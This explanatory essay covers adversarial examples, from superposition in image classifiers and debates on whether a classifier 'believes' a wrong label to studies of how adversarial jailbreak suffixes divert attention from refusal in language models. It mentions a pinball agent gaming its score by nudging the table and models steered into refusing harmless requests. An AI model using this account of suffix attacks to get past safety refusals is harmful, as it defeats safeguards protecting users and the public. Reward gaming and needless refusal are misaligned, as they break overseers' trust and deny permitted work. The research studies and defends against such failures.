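A network often has to keep track of more things than it has numbers to record. ResNet-18, a common classifier, chooses among 1,000 labels using just 512 activations. It can do this because a concept can correspond to a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "superposition" to mean storing more features than a network has dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. When five features were often present together, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

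The cost is interference, which is easiest to see with three features in two dimensions. Call them stripes, fur and leaves, and represent them by three arrows of length 1 on a flat page, 120 degrees apart. To store a picture, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow. Since any two of the arrows have an overlap of −½, the reading for stripes is

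strength of stripes − ½ × strength of fur − ½ × strength of leaves

and the other two readings work in the same way. A picture with stripes of strength 1 and nothing else gives readings of 1, −½ and −½. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the network recovers the picture perfectly.

Now someone adds fur and leaves, each at a strength of 0.4. The reading for stripes falls to 0.6, although the stripes haven't changed. The readings for fur and leaves are both −0.3 and are set to zero, so the only remaining effect of the additions is the lower reading for stripes. A later layer that needs a reading of at least 0.7 to detect stripes won't detect them. With all three features at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

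This overlap causes little error in training because the features rarely occur together in ordinary pictures, but an attacker can combine them. In a large network the overlaps are much smaller, but there are many more of them. If 500 features each overlap with stripes by 0.02 and an attacker shifts each of them by 0.05 in the harmful direction, the reading for stripes moves by 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied to features instead of pixels. It suggests that a perturbation looks like static because most of the features it disturbs have no connection with the label except this overlap.

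### Testing whether superposition is to blame

Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition set in, their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. But they were reluctant to guess how much of the problem in real networks superposition explains.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested for a causal link between superposition and vulnerability to attack. In small networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they increased superposition by making the features rarer, and the networks generally became more vulnerable. They also trained similar networks to resist attack, and superposition decreased. However, vulnerability dropped at the point where networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, and some networks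 resisted attack better than expected from their amount of superposition.

Nobody can directly count the features in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis used indirect measures for ResNet-18. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild ResNet-18's activations from a small number of active features. It did this more accurately for versions of ResNet-18 that resisted attack, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They say they know of no other explanation, but a network trained to ignore fine detail may simply have activations that are easier to summarise. Adversarial pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 to 351 for attacks that take many gradient steps, but only to 128 for attacks that take one. A single step is often enough to fool a network, so the effect can't depend on a large rise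 in active features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made a more exact prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They gave small networks lists of numbers, each of which counted as evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. The networks had to pass this information through a middle layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. The researchers calculated the most damaging perturbation from how the classes were arranged in that layer, then compared it with the one a standard search found. The agreement was between 0.92 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

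That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these networks are linear. The most damaging direction follows from their weights whether or not any features overlap, so a gradient search ought to find it. Removing superposition is a better test. When the researchers gave the middle layer as many dimensions as there were classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer.

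They also explained why attacks made for one network can fool another. When the evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The results for image classifiers are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changed the answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", much as expected from the overlaps between the classes. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the networks classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy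 rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded.

A narrow layer was not essential. A strong penalty on large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, made networks use fewer of their available dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Even so, the prediction works best for networks under unusual pressure to use few dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary. The classifier for 3s and 7s suggests that it isn't, because it computes a single score and does not have to fit many concepts into few dimensions.

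The superposition and non-robust features explanations also differ on where the weakness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a pattern's fragility to properties of the photographs. In Stevinson and colleagues' explanation, the same pattern could be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on which other features share its space. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations work as training material because they activate interfering combinations of useful features. This would reconcile the two explanations, but they did not test it.

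### Training networks to resist

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds perturbed pictures with their correct labels to the training set and keeps updating those pictures as the network changes. The early version by Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network also got slightly better at ordinary digits. When it misclassified an adversarial example, though, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

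On harder tasks, adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues would expect this, because a network that can't rely on non-robust features has less information to work with. They also achieved some robustness without adversarial training. They used a robust network to rebuild the training pictures so that the pictures contained mainly the features that network relied on, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network resisted attack fairly well, while one trained on pictures rebuilt with a standard classifier had almost no resistance. Superposition offers another reason for the loss of accuracy, because a network has to store fewer features to reduce interference between them. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, adversarial training eliminated superposition completely only when the attacks were 80% as large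 as the input.

A network is robust only to particular kinds and sizes of change, so one that withstands shifts of 0.007 per pixel may fail under larger ones. Some methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a particular answer, which is a stronger guarantee than surviving the attacks someone has tried. These methods have not solved the problem. In 2025 Gorton and Lewis still described adversarial training as the dominant defence, although it takes a lot of computing and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Stevinson and colleagues say in the 2026 version of their paper that attackers can still reliably generate adversarial examples.

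## By whose standard the classifier is wrong

Testing other networks on the altered panda image might show whether the static resembles something in photographs of gibbons, but it wouldn't settle whether "gibbon" is a mistake. That depends on the standard used to judge the answer, and there are at least four for a classifier: the label a person would give, the objective used in training, the purpose of the people who built the network, and whatever the network's internal states represent. These usually agree on ordinary photographs but can conflict on adversarial examples.

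### Four standards

A person who looks at the altered picture sees a panda, so "gibbon" is wrong by the human label. The picture's history supports that label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that a photograph is of Judy rather than her identical twin Trudy because Judy was involved in the right way in producing it. A panda was involved in producing the panda photograph, and adding static doesn't change that. Some other adversarial images are nonsense patterns generated from scratch, with no animal involved, so the human label records only what people see in them.

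The training objective is harder to apply. The usual loss for one picture is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. The original picture, with "panda" at 57.7%, has a loss of 0.55. In the altered copy "gibbon" gets 99.3%, which leaves at most 0.7% for "panda" and gives a loss of at least 4.96. But this calculation requires someone to supply the label "panda", and the altered picture was never in the training set, so ordinary training included no loss for it. If the developers had used adversarial training, the objective would have covered similar pictures, and "gibbon" would be an error by that standard too.

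A network can also meet its objective but fail its designers' purpose. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes a network that outscored people at a pinball video game. It moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the virtual table so that the ball triggered the switch indefinitely. On a real table, a few strong nudges would probably have ended its turn. The network succeeded if its designers only wanted points, but not if they wanted it to play pinball. GoogLeNet's designers presumably wanted it to name what is in a photograph, so the answer "gibbon" fails their purpose, whether or not such a failure counts as a malfunction.

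The last standard matters most when we talk about beliefs. A belief is false when the world differs from how the belief represents it, whatever anyone else wanted or expected. To find out whether GoogLeNet had a false belief, we would need to know what its internal states represent.

### Buckner's argument about artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes up a related question in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). He asks whether scientists should trust features that networks use but people can't see. His argument runs roughly as follows:

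1. Some of these features help networks label new, unaltered photographs correctly, so they are not just random noise.
2. A feature can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact, a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world.
3. A feature that people can't see can also be a real property of the thing observed.
4. So we can't tell which kind a feature is from its usefulness or from our failure to see it.
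5. Mistaking an artefact for a real property leads to false conclusions, but discarding every invisible feature wastes information.

He concludes that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that neural networks produce, including what causes them and when they can be used safely.

The first premise relies on the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing. This shows that the premise doesn't hold for every adversarial example, but the argument only requires it to hold for some.

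Other instruments illustrate the second premise. A lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light source was, but there was no flare in the scene. In a longer first version, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner recalls that when he lived in Germany, he used to cycle through a forest where flickering sunlight brought on a visual migraine, with a jagged arc spreading across his field of vision. He had these migraines nowhere else in the country, so the arc was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

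Buckner's closest comparison is with the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but distorts the signal's height. It could help someone measure a heart rate, but dangerously mislead someone using the height to calibrate a pacemaker. He accepts that if "artefact" means an unwanted pattern, the same pattern can be an artefact for one purpose and not for another. But its origin is the same either way, and someone who knows the origin can judge when to rely on the pattern.

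To support the third premise, he points to animals with four kinds of colour receptor, where most people have three. Plumage that looks dull to us may be striking to a bird with four, and the colour difference is real.

Buckner argues that evolution gives us a reason to trust features that seem natural to human perception, but no reason to reject the rest. He draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Before that time, every green emerald is also grue, yet only "emeralds are green" seems a sensible basis for prediction. W. V. Quine suggested that we favour properties like green because evolution favoured ancestors who noticed properties worth tracking. But our ancestors had no need to predict how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold, on its first entry in a protein-folding competition, beat the best analytical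 models on 40 of 43 test proteins, and Buckner speculates that it may have relied on patterns too complex and spread out for people to grasp.

### How to tell an artefact from a real pattern

Buckner first suggests that researchers classify the features and find out which design choices produce them. This approach worked for the faint checkerboards that early image generators left in their pictures. Researchers traced the checkerboards to the step size of one operation and learned to reduce them.

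Buckner also recommends triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully trustworthy. They ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Likewise, a feature that many different networks detect is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. He admits that researchers who don't know which design choices cause artefacts won't know which ones to vary.

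In superposition, interference between overlapping features comes from the network's limited space and the statistics of its training data, so it fits Buckner's definition of an artefact. Stevinson and colleagues used small networks to show that networks trained on similar data can share the same interference. Ten networks might therefore agree on "gibbon" because they share an artefact. Comparing networks that differ in how much room they have for separate features would be more informative.

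Buckner's longer version adds another test, which is to intervene and see what changes. Taking migraine medicine changes nothing in the forest, which is good evidence that the arc isn't part of it. If chemists could produce a particular fold by manipulating one of AlphaFold's hidden patterns, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real.

### A feature that stops working and a feature nobody can see

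Suppose most of the gibbon photographs in a collection come from one zoo, where fine wire netting leaves a faint grid across the pictures. A network trained on the collection learns to identify gibbons by the grid. It does well on test pictures from the same collection but fails on pictures from a second zoo that has no netting. Boge calls this kind of failure the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Particle physicists risk the same problem when they train networks on simulated collisions. The simulations assume particular masses for undiscovered particles, and a network that learns to depend on those values may miss a particle with a different mass.

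Buckner would first separate features that predict reliably from those that don't. The grid predicts reliably at one zoo but not at the other, so the sorting depends on which pictures researchers use. The netting was really there, so the grid isn't an artefact of the network. Buckner's choice between real patterns and artefacts needs to allow for real patterns that are connected with the label only by accident. Artefacts can also keep predicting well in new data, as lens flares do in every photograph taken with the same lens.

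Suppose instead that gibbon fur scatters light in a pattern that no other animal's fur produces and no person can see. A network that uses this pattern recognises gibbons at every zoo. Boge worries about cases like this in science, where a network might predict successfully from features that researchers have no concepts for. Buckner sees such cases more as an opportunity. If the pattern passed his tests, zoologists would have good reason to use it.

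But if somebody added the fur pattern to a photograph of a panda, "gibbon" would still be the wrong name for the animal. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote because it has the right watermark has relied on a good sign, but the note is still forged. Similarly, if the static in the panda picture imitates a feature that all gibbons have, the classifier's error is more reasonable, but it is still an error. "Gibbon" would be correct only as an answer to a different question, such as whether the picture contains a certain texture.

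### Gibbon, or gibbon or this texture

Whether the network was answering that other question depends on what its internal states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that machine-learning researchers call almost any useful internal encoding a representation, while philosophers usually require more than a correlation with something in the world. One reason philosophers require more is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous.

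Suppose a state in someone's brain means "dog" because dogs cause it. A fox seen from far away in poor light also causes it. We would like to say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one could just as well mean "dog or fox", and then the person has made no mistake. The state might also mean a certain pattern of light on the retina, since that pattern is one of the steps by which the dog causes it.

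Let G be the pattern of activations that gives "gibbon" its high score. Photographs of gibbons cause G, and so does the altered panda. If the static contains a texture that also occurs in photographs of gibbons, G could mean at least three things:

| What G means | Photograph of a gibbon | Altered panda |
|---|---|---|
| There is a gibbon | Correct | Misrepresentation |
| There is a gibbon or this texture | Correct | Correct |
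| There is this texture | Correct, but not about an animal | Correct, but not about an animal |

The same question applies to the state behind "panda" or any other label. Correlation can't settle it in favour of the first row, because the second row fits every case in which G occurs. Looking at typical examples can also mislead. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that units that seemed to detect particular objects in real photographs also responded to adversarial images without those objects.

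One proposed solution counts only causes that operate under normal conditions. This excludes the altered panda, but it does not rule out the third row, because the texture also occurs in ordinary photographs of gibbons and helps to cause G there.

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state gets its meaning during a period of training, and that if anything else sets it off afterwards, that is an error. Fodor objected that nobody can say when a creature has finished learning. This isn't a problem for GoogLeNet, whose weights are fixed once training ends. His other objection, which is harder to answer, concerns a pupil who is taught to recognise dogs. If a fox had appeared just before the end of training, it would have set off the same state, so the pupil might as well have learned "dog or fox". Only the teacher's intention rules this out. An altered panda at the end of GoogLeNet's training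 could likewise have produced "gibbon". The program would then have adjusted the weights, but only because a person had labelled the image "panda". On this account, what G represents depends on the human label, so the fourth standard depends on the first.

Fodor's own solution relies on a one-way dependence. Foxes set off the dog state only because dogs do, while dogs would set it off even if foxes didn't. This doesn't clearly help with G. If gibbons lost the texture, the texture could still cause G, and if G stopped responding to the texture, gibbons might still cause it through their faces or long arms. Neither connection depends on the other, so Fodor's rule may not give G any meaning. A perturbation of Nakkiran's kind is more like an electrode that sets off the dog state directly, and hardly anyone would count the electrode as part of what the state means.

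Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's view that states can acquire content through learning and successful use. On this view, a state's content depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. If a state makes a rabbit freeze, and freezing saves the rabbit from dogs, there is some reason to say that the state is about dogs. Apart from producing a label, GoogLeNet does nothing with G that would work better if a gibbon were present than if only the texture were.

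*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a more hopeful view of finding misrepresentation inside a network. It describes a hypothetical network that closely but imperfectly follows a simple procedure for telling whether two shapes are the same. Where the network departs from the procedure, it is natural to say that one of its states misrepresents two different shapes as the same. By this reasoning, G would mean "gibbon" if a procedure for recognising gibbons described the network's computation well, with a few exceptions. But if the network relies heavily on textures, a procedure for detecting textures might describe it just as simply and with fewer exceptions.

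### "The model believed it was a gibbon"

The disjunction problem arises for people's thoughts too, and philosophers have no agreed solution, so the problem alone doesn't show that GoogLeNet has no beliefs. But we have more evidence of what people's thoughts mean. A walker who takes a distant fox for a dog may come closer and say that she was wrong. This would be odd if her earlier thought had meant "dog or fox", because then it would have been true. She can also think of a dog without judging that one is present, for example when somebody asks what kind of animal is called Fido. GoogLeNet can't take a second look and correct itself, and for it, having "gibbon" in mind is no different from answering "gibbon".

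Boge suggests that pandas and gibbons may be nothing more than pixel patterns to GoogLeNet. In his view, networks have "functional concept proxies", structures that function as concepts in some tasks but not in others. He finds it contrived to say that they have alien concepts instead, and compares the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a wanted man wearing a little make-up. This comparison is not quite fair, because a change that is small to us may be large by the measure the network uses. A contact lens that a guard wouldn't notice can fool an iris scanner. Boge's argument about the links between concepts is better. Someone who has the concept of a gibbon can connect it with apes, trees and long arms, and add new connections as she learns more.

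"The model labelled it a gibbon" is true, and the label is wrong because people use "gibbon" for a kind of ape that the image does not show. "The model believed it was a gibbon" is true only if the network's state G means "gibbon" and also functions as a belief. If G means "gibbon or this texture", or only the texture, the network represented nothing falsely, and the mistake is to read its output as a statement about the animal.

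## What adversarial suffixes do inside a language model

A chatbot can be tested in more ways than GoogLeNet, because it can refuse a request, give a reason and answer questions about it. If it refuses because it takes the request to be harmful, there should be signs of this in more than one place. An adversarial suffix stops the chatbot from refusing, and researchers have traced some of what changes inside the model when this happens.

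*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) first demonstrated these suffixes on chat models. Some of the strings also worked on requests and models that had not been used in the search, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This was the more worrying result, because it suggested that a string found on a freely available model might work on a company's private one.

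Transfer has turned out to be much less reliable than that. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested strings on 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They measured how much each string raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered harmfully. They reproduced some of the earlier results, including the success on GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. When they repeated the original set-up, the average rise was zero for three of the open models, versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. Strings made for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights failed on the one with 13 billion, and vice versa. The strings made for the larger Llama 2 raised the rate by an average of only 4 percentage points even on that model.

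The type of safety training seemed to affect how well models resisted suffixes. Developers had trained the most resistant models on judgements of which of two answers is better. Models trained only on examples of good answers were much easier to attack, even when they refused a range of plain requests. A model's refusal of a plain request is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse the same request with a suffix.

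### How a request affects the reply

To refuse a request, a language model has to carry information about it to the place where the reply begins. The step that does this is called attention. The other steps in a layer work on one token at a time, while attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads. For a given token, a head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to that token and each one before it, and these weights add up to 1. If A is the weight that a later token gives to an earlier one, the head passes on

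A × (the earlier token's activations, multiplied by the head's learned weights)

and adds up these contributions from all the tokens.

Chat programs also insert a few marker tokens after the user's message to show where it ends and the model's turn begins. These markers are the same in every conversation, so any information about the request in their activations must have come through attention. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activations at the last marker.

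An adversarial suffix sits between the request and these markers. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so weight on the suffix is unavailable to the request. If the weight from a marker to the suffix is 0.7, only 0.3 is left for everything else, including the request.

### The refusal direction

To follow refusal through a model, researchers need a way to measure it before any reply appears. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the activations at the markers and calculated

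r = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

This gave one list of numbers for each layer and marker. The researchers kept the list that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests and called it the refusal direction.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference, (4, 0). Its second number is 0 because the second activation has the same average for both kinds of request. Researchers can measure how closely the activations for a new request point in this direction. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Activations of (4, 3) would score 0.8.

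Any two sets of requests will differ in their average activations, so the existence of r does not show that the model uses it. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues added r to the activations of 13 open models, with up to 72 billion weights. The models began to refuse harmless requests. One refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

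Arditi and colleagues then tested a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, a small model from Alibaba. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last marker, the activations for the unchanged requests pointed strongly in the refusal direction. Random suffixes made little difference, but the adversarial suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests.

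The random suffixes show that not just any nonsense after a request confuses the model. The researchers also looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally put much of their attention weight on the request, but with the adversarial suffix much of that weight moved to the suffix, and their contribution fell sharply. Diverting attention from the request is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence from one string in one model was only a correlation between where the weight went and whether the model refused.

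### Cutting the path from the suffix

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the mechanism directly. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They used only one request in the search for each suffix, but most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the others, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

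The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the conversation at a time. Blocking attention to the markers almost always made the model refuse again, while blocking attention to the opening words of the reply only occasionally did. To test whether the suffix worked only by making the model begin with a word of agreement, after which the rest would follow, the researchers fixed the opening words. Blocking attention to the markers still stopped most of the attacks.

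They also ran the test in reverse, copying what attention had delivered to the markers in a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. In most of 300 such pairs, the failed attack then succeeded, even though its text had not changed. So most of the effect passes through a few tokens that are the same in every conversation.

To measure how much of the markers' information came from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated each part's share of the total that attention delivers to the last marker. If Y is that total and P is the contribution from one part of the conversation, the share is

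(P · Y) ÷ (Y · Y)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose the request contributes (1, 2) and the suffix contributes (3, −2). The total is (4, 0), so the request's share is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%, and the suffix's is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. The second entries cancel out. That part of the request's contribution is lost, although the request supplied it in full.

In Gemma 2, the request's share shrank from the early layers onward, until the suffix accounted for nearly everything in the later layers. The suffixes' share was more than 1.5 times that of other added text, including random characters, formatting instructions and handwritten demands that the model cooperate. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have a larger share, though the relationship was moderate (a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where it was clearest). The relationship held even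 among attempts that all ended in refusal, so the share doesn't simply reflect whether an attack succeeded.

The last experiment tested a defence based on this. The researchers reduced the largest 1% of the contributions that attention passed from the user's message to the markers, each to a tenth of its size, without specifying which part of the message was the suffix. They chose 1,500 attack prompts so that about 60% succeeded against each undefended model.

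| Model | Attacks that succeeded before | Attacks that succeeded after | Largest drop on two ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) | 60.0% | 9.3% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 60.0% | 16.3% | 1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 60.0% | 23.7% | 1.6 points |

The defence more than halved the success rate in all three models while barely affecting ordinary performance. This is good evidence that the path matters, but weaker evidence about why, because blocking it would also stop an honest argument from working. The comparison with handwritten demands is more informative about how a suffix differs from a persuasive message. The demands are meaningful text that asks the model to cooperate, yet they got a much smaller share than the gibberish did. If the suffixes were only another way of asking, there would be no obvious reason for such a large difference.

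### Why some suffixes work on other requests

If a suffix were something like an argument for answering a particular request, it should work best on other requests about similar things. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), using Qwen 2.5, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. For each model they made 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 results per model.

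The researchers measured how similar requests were in meaning in two ways, from the model's own activations and with a separate program for comparing sentences. Suffixes transferred slightly better between similar requests, but in the 2026 version of the study, similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success in Qwen and almost none in Vicuna. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

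Ball and colleagues then compared three measurements based on the refusal direction. One was how strongly the plain request pointed towards refusal. Another, which they call the push, was how far the suffix moved the activations away from refusal:

push = (a · r) − (b · r)

Here a stands for the activations on the plain request and b for those with the suffix added. In the two-number model above, a suffix that changed the activations from (4, 3) to (1, 3) would have a push of 16 − 4, or 12. The third measurement was how far the activations moved at right angles to the refusal direction, which is zero in this example because the second activation stays the same.

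In three of the four models, the push was the strongest predictor of whether an attack would succeed. When it rose by one standard deviation and the other measurements stayed at their averages, the odds of success rose about 21-fold in Qwen and threefold in Llama 3.2. In Vicuna, the best predictor was how strongly the plain request pointed towards refusal. Movement at right angles had a smaller effect, helping attacks in two models and hindering them in the other two. Together, the three measurements explained 69% of the variation in Qwen but only 19% in Llama 3.2.

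These figures describe what happens better than they explain it. Ball and colleagues measured the push just before the reply, with the suffix already in place. If the model's activations no longer look like refusal at that point, it is unlikely to refuse, but this doesn't show what changed the activations. The comparison with meaning is more informative, because the researchers could measure how similar two requests were before adding any suffix, and that similarity turned out to matter very little.

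Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes made for one model on another. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 showed much the same pattern on Qwen as Qwen's own suffixes did. When suffixes made for Qwen were used on Llama 3.2, none of the three measurements had a statistically significant effect, but so few of these attacks succeeded that the data could hardly have revealed one. Their evidence on transfer between models, the part of the original discovery that caused the most alarm, therefore comes from a single pair of models and is clear in only one direction.

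The suffix experiments by Arditi, Ben-Tov, Ball and their colleagues all used open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, which are small by 2026 standards. Their suffixes all came from the family of search methods that Zou and colleagues introduced. Larger models and other kinds of attack may work differently. An attack may also fail on a commercial system because a separate filter blocked it, in which case the failure reveals nothing about the model.

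### Whether the model still registers the harm

The "refusal direction" is named for what it does, but what it represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name. This matters for explanations in terms of belief, because if the direction represents harm, a suffix stops the model from representing the request as harmful, whereas if it represents only refusal, the model may still represent the harm and comply anyway.

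Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They calculated one direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the user's message, and another by comparing activations for refused and accepted requests at the last marker. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

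The researchers tested whether the two directions do different things by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the first direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the second generally left it at "No". So the first direction affects whether the model classifies the request as harmful, and the second mostly affects whether it refuses.

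Zhao and colleagues then looked at attacks that had succeeded. They compared each prompt's activations at the end of the user's message with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, and classed the prompt by whichever average was closer. They did the same for requests reworded to be persuasive.

| Model | Suffix prompts classed as harmful | Persuasive prompts classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
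| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2 (7 billion) | 100% | 75.0% |

Persuasion often made the request look harmless inside the model, as expected if it changes something like a belief, but suffixes almost never did. The suffix result fits the findings of Ben-Tov and colleagues, since a model could register the harm at the end of the message and then fail to carry that information to the markers. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that developers use as a filter, also classified at least 97.8% of the suffix prompts as harmful, so the gibberish does not hide the request.

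Zhao and colleagues call the measurement behind these percentages the model's "belief" in harmfulness, but being closer to one average than to another is only a correlation, and Landau and Keren's point that philosophers require more than correlation applies here too. Strings of gibberish might also land nearer the harmful average just because they are unusual inputs. Attaching the same suffixes to harmless requests would test this. If those requests also landed nearer the harmful average, the figures in the table would mean much less. The experiment with the added question is better evidence of something like a judgement, because the same direction altered the answer to a different question. But it used requests without suffixes, so it does not show how a model would answer about a request with one.

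*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) complicates the claim that suffixes suppress refusal itself. It examined successful attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Some attention heads, mostly in early layers, stopped contributing to the refusal direction, but others in the middle layers kept contributing, some more strongly than before. This suggests that part of the refusal signal remains when the model complies. However, the study mixed suffixes with several other types of attack, so the pattern for suffixes alone might be different. Only 378 attacks on one model and 176 on the other met its criteria, out of about 10,000 attempts.

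Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that each influence refusal while barely affecting one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were dangerous, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it worded the refusal. Some of the movement that Ball and colleagues recorded at right angles to refusal may therefore have been away from another kind of refusal.

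It is still not enough to say that a chatbot declines because it believes a request is harmful and wants to avoid harm. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the model keeps the supposed belief when it complies, so we would also need to explain what happened to the goal. The nearest human case is Stich's Smith, who bought the chocolate despite the hives, but his craving explains why he did it. The suffix has no obvious equivalent of that craving, unless the gibberish means something to the model that it doesn't mean to us.

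## Whether gibberish prompts carry meaning for the model

An adversarial suffix could play the same role as Smith's craving if the gibberish gave the chatbot a reason to comply, in a form that people can't read. According to this content hypothesis, the string carries a message that the model recovers, and the response makes sense once the message is translated. Similarly, if a man reads a telegram in Hungarian and runs to the station, an onlooker who knows no Hungarian is baffled until someone explains that the man's sister is arriving. According to the rival trigger hypothesis, certain tokens set off the response much as a flashing light sets off a seizure, and the string contains no message to translate.

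If a string carries a message, changing part of it should change the response to match, as changing "noon" to "midnight" in the telegram would change when the man runs. The model should also be able to use the message for purposes the string wasn't made for. A trigger should have only one effect, and altering it should either make no difference or stop it working. Fragility alone doesn't show that a string lacks content, because one wrong digit ruins a telephone number. Success on several models doesn't show that it has content either, because adversarial images also transfer between networks.

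Most of the evidence comes from harmless tasks, such as naming a continent or counting the arms of starfish.

### Strings that replace a readable prompt

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for strings that could stand in for ordinary prompts. They collected 100 of a model's responses to a prompt and had a program find a different string that made the same responses likely. They call such a string an evil twin. To measure how closely it matches the original, they calculated

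distance = average of [ln(probability of a response after the original) − ln(its probability after the twin)]

over responses that the model gives to the original. A response with a probability of 2% after the original and 1% after the twin contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. If every response is equally likely after both prompts, the distance is zero.

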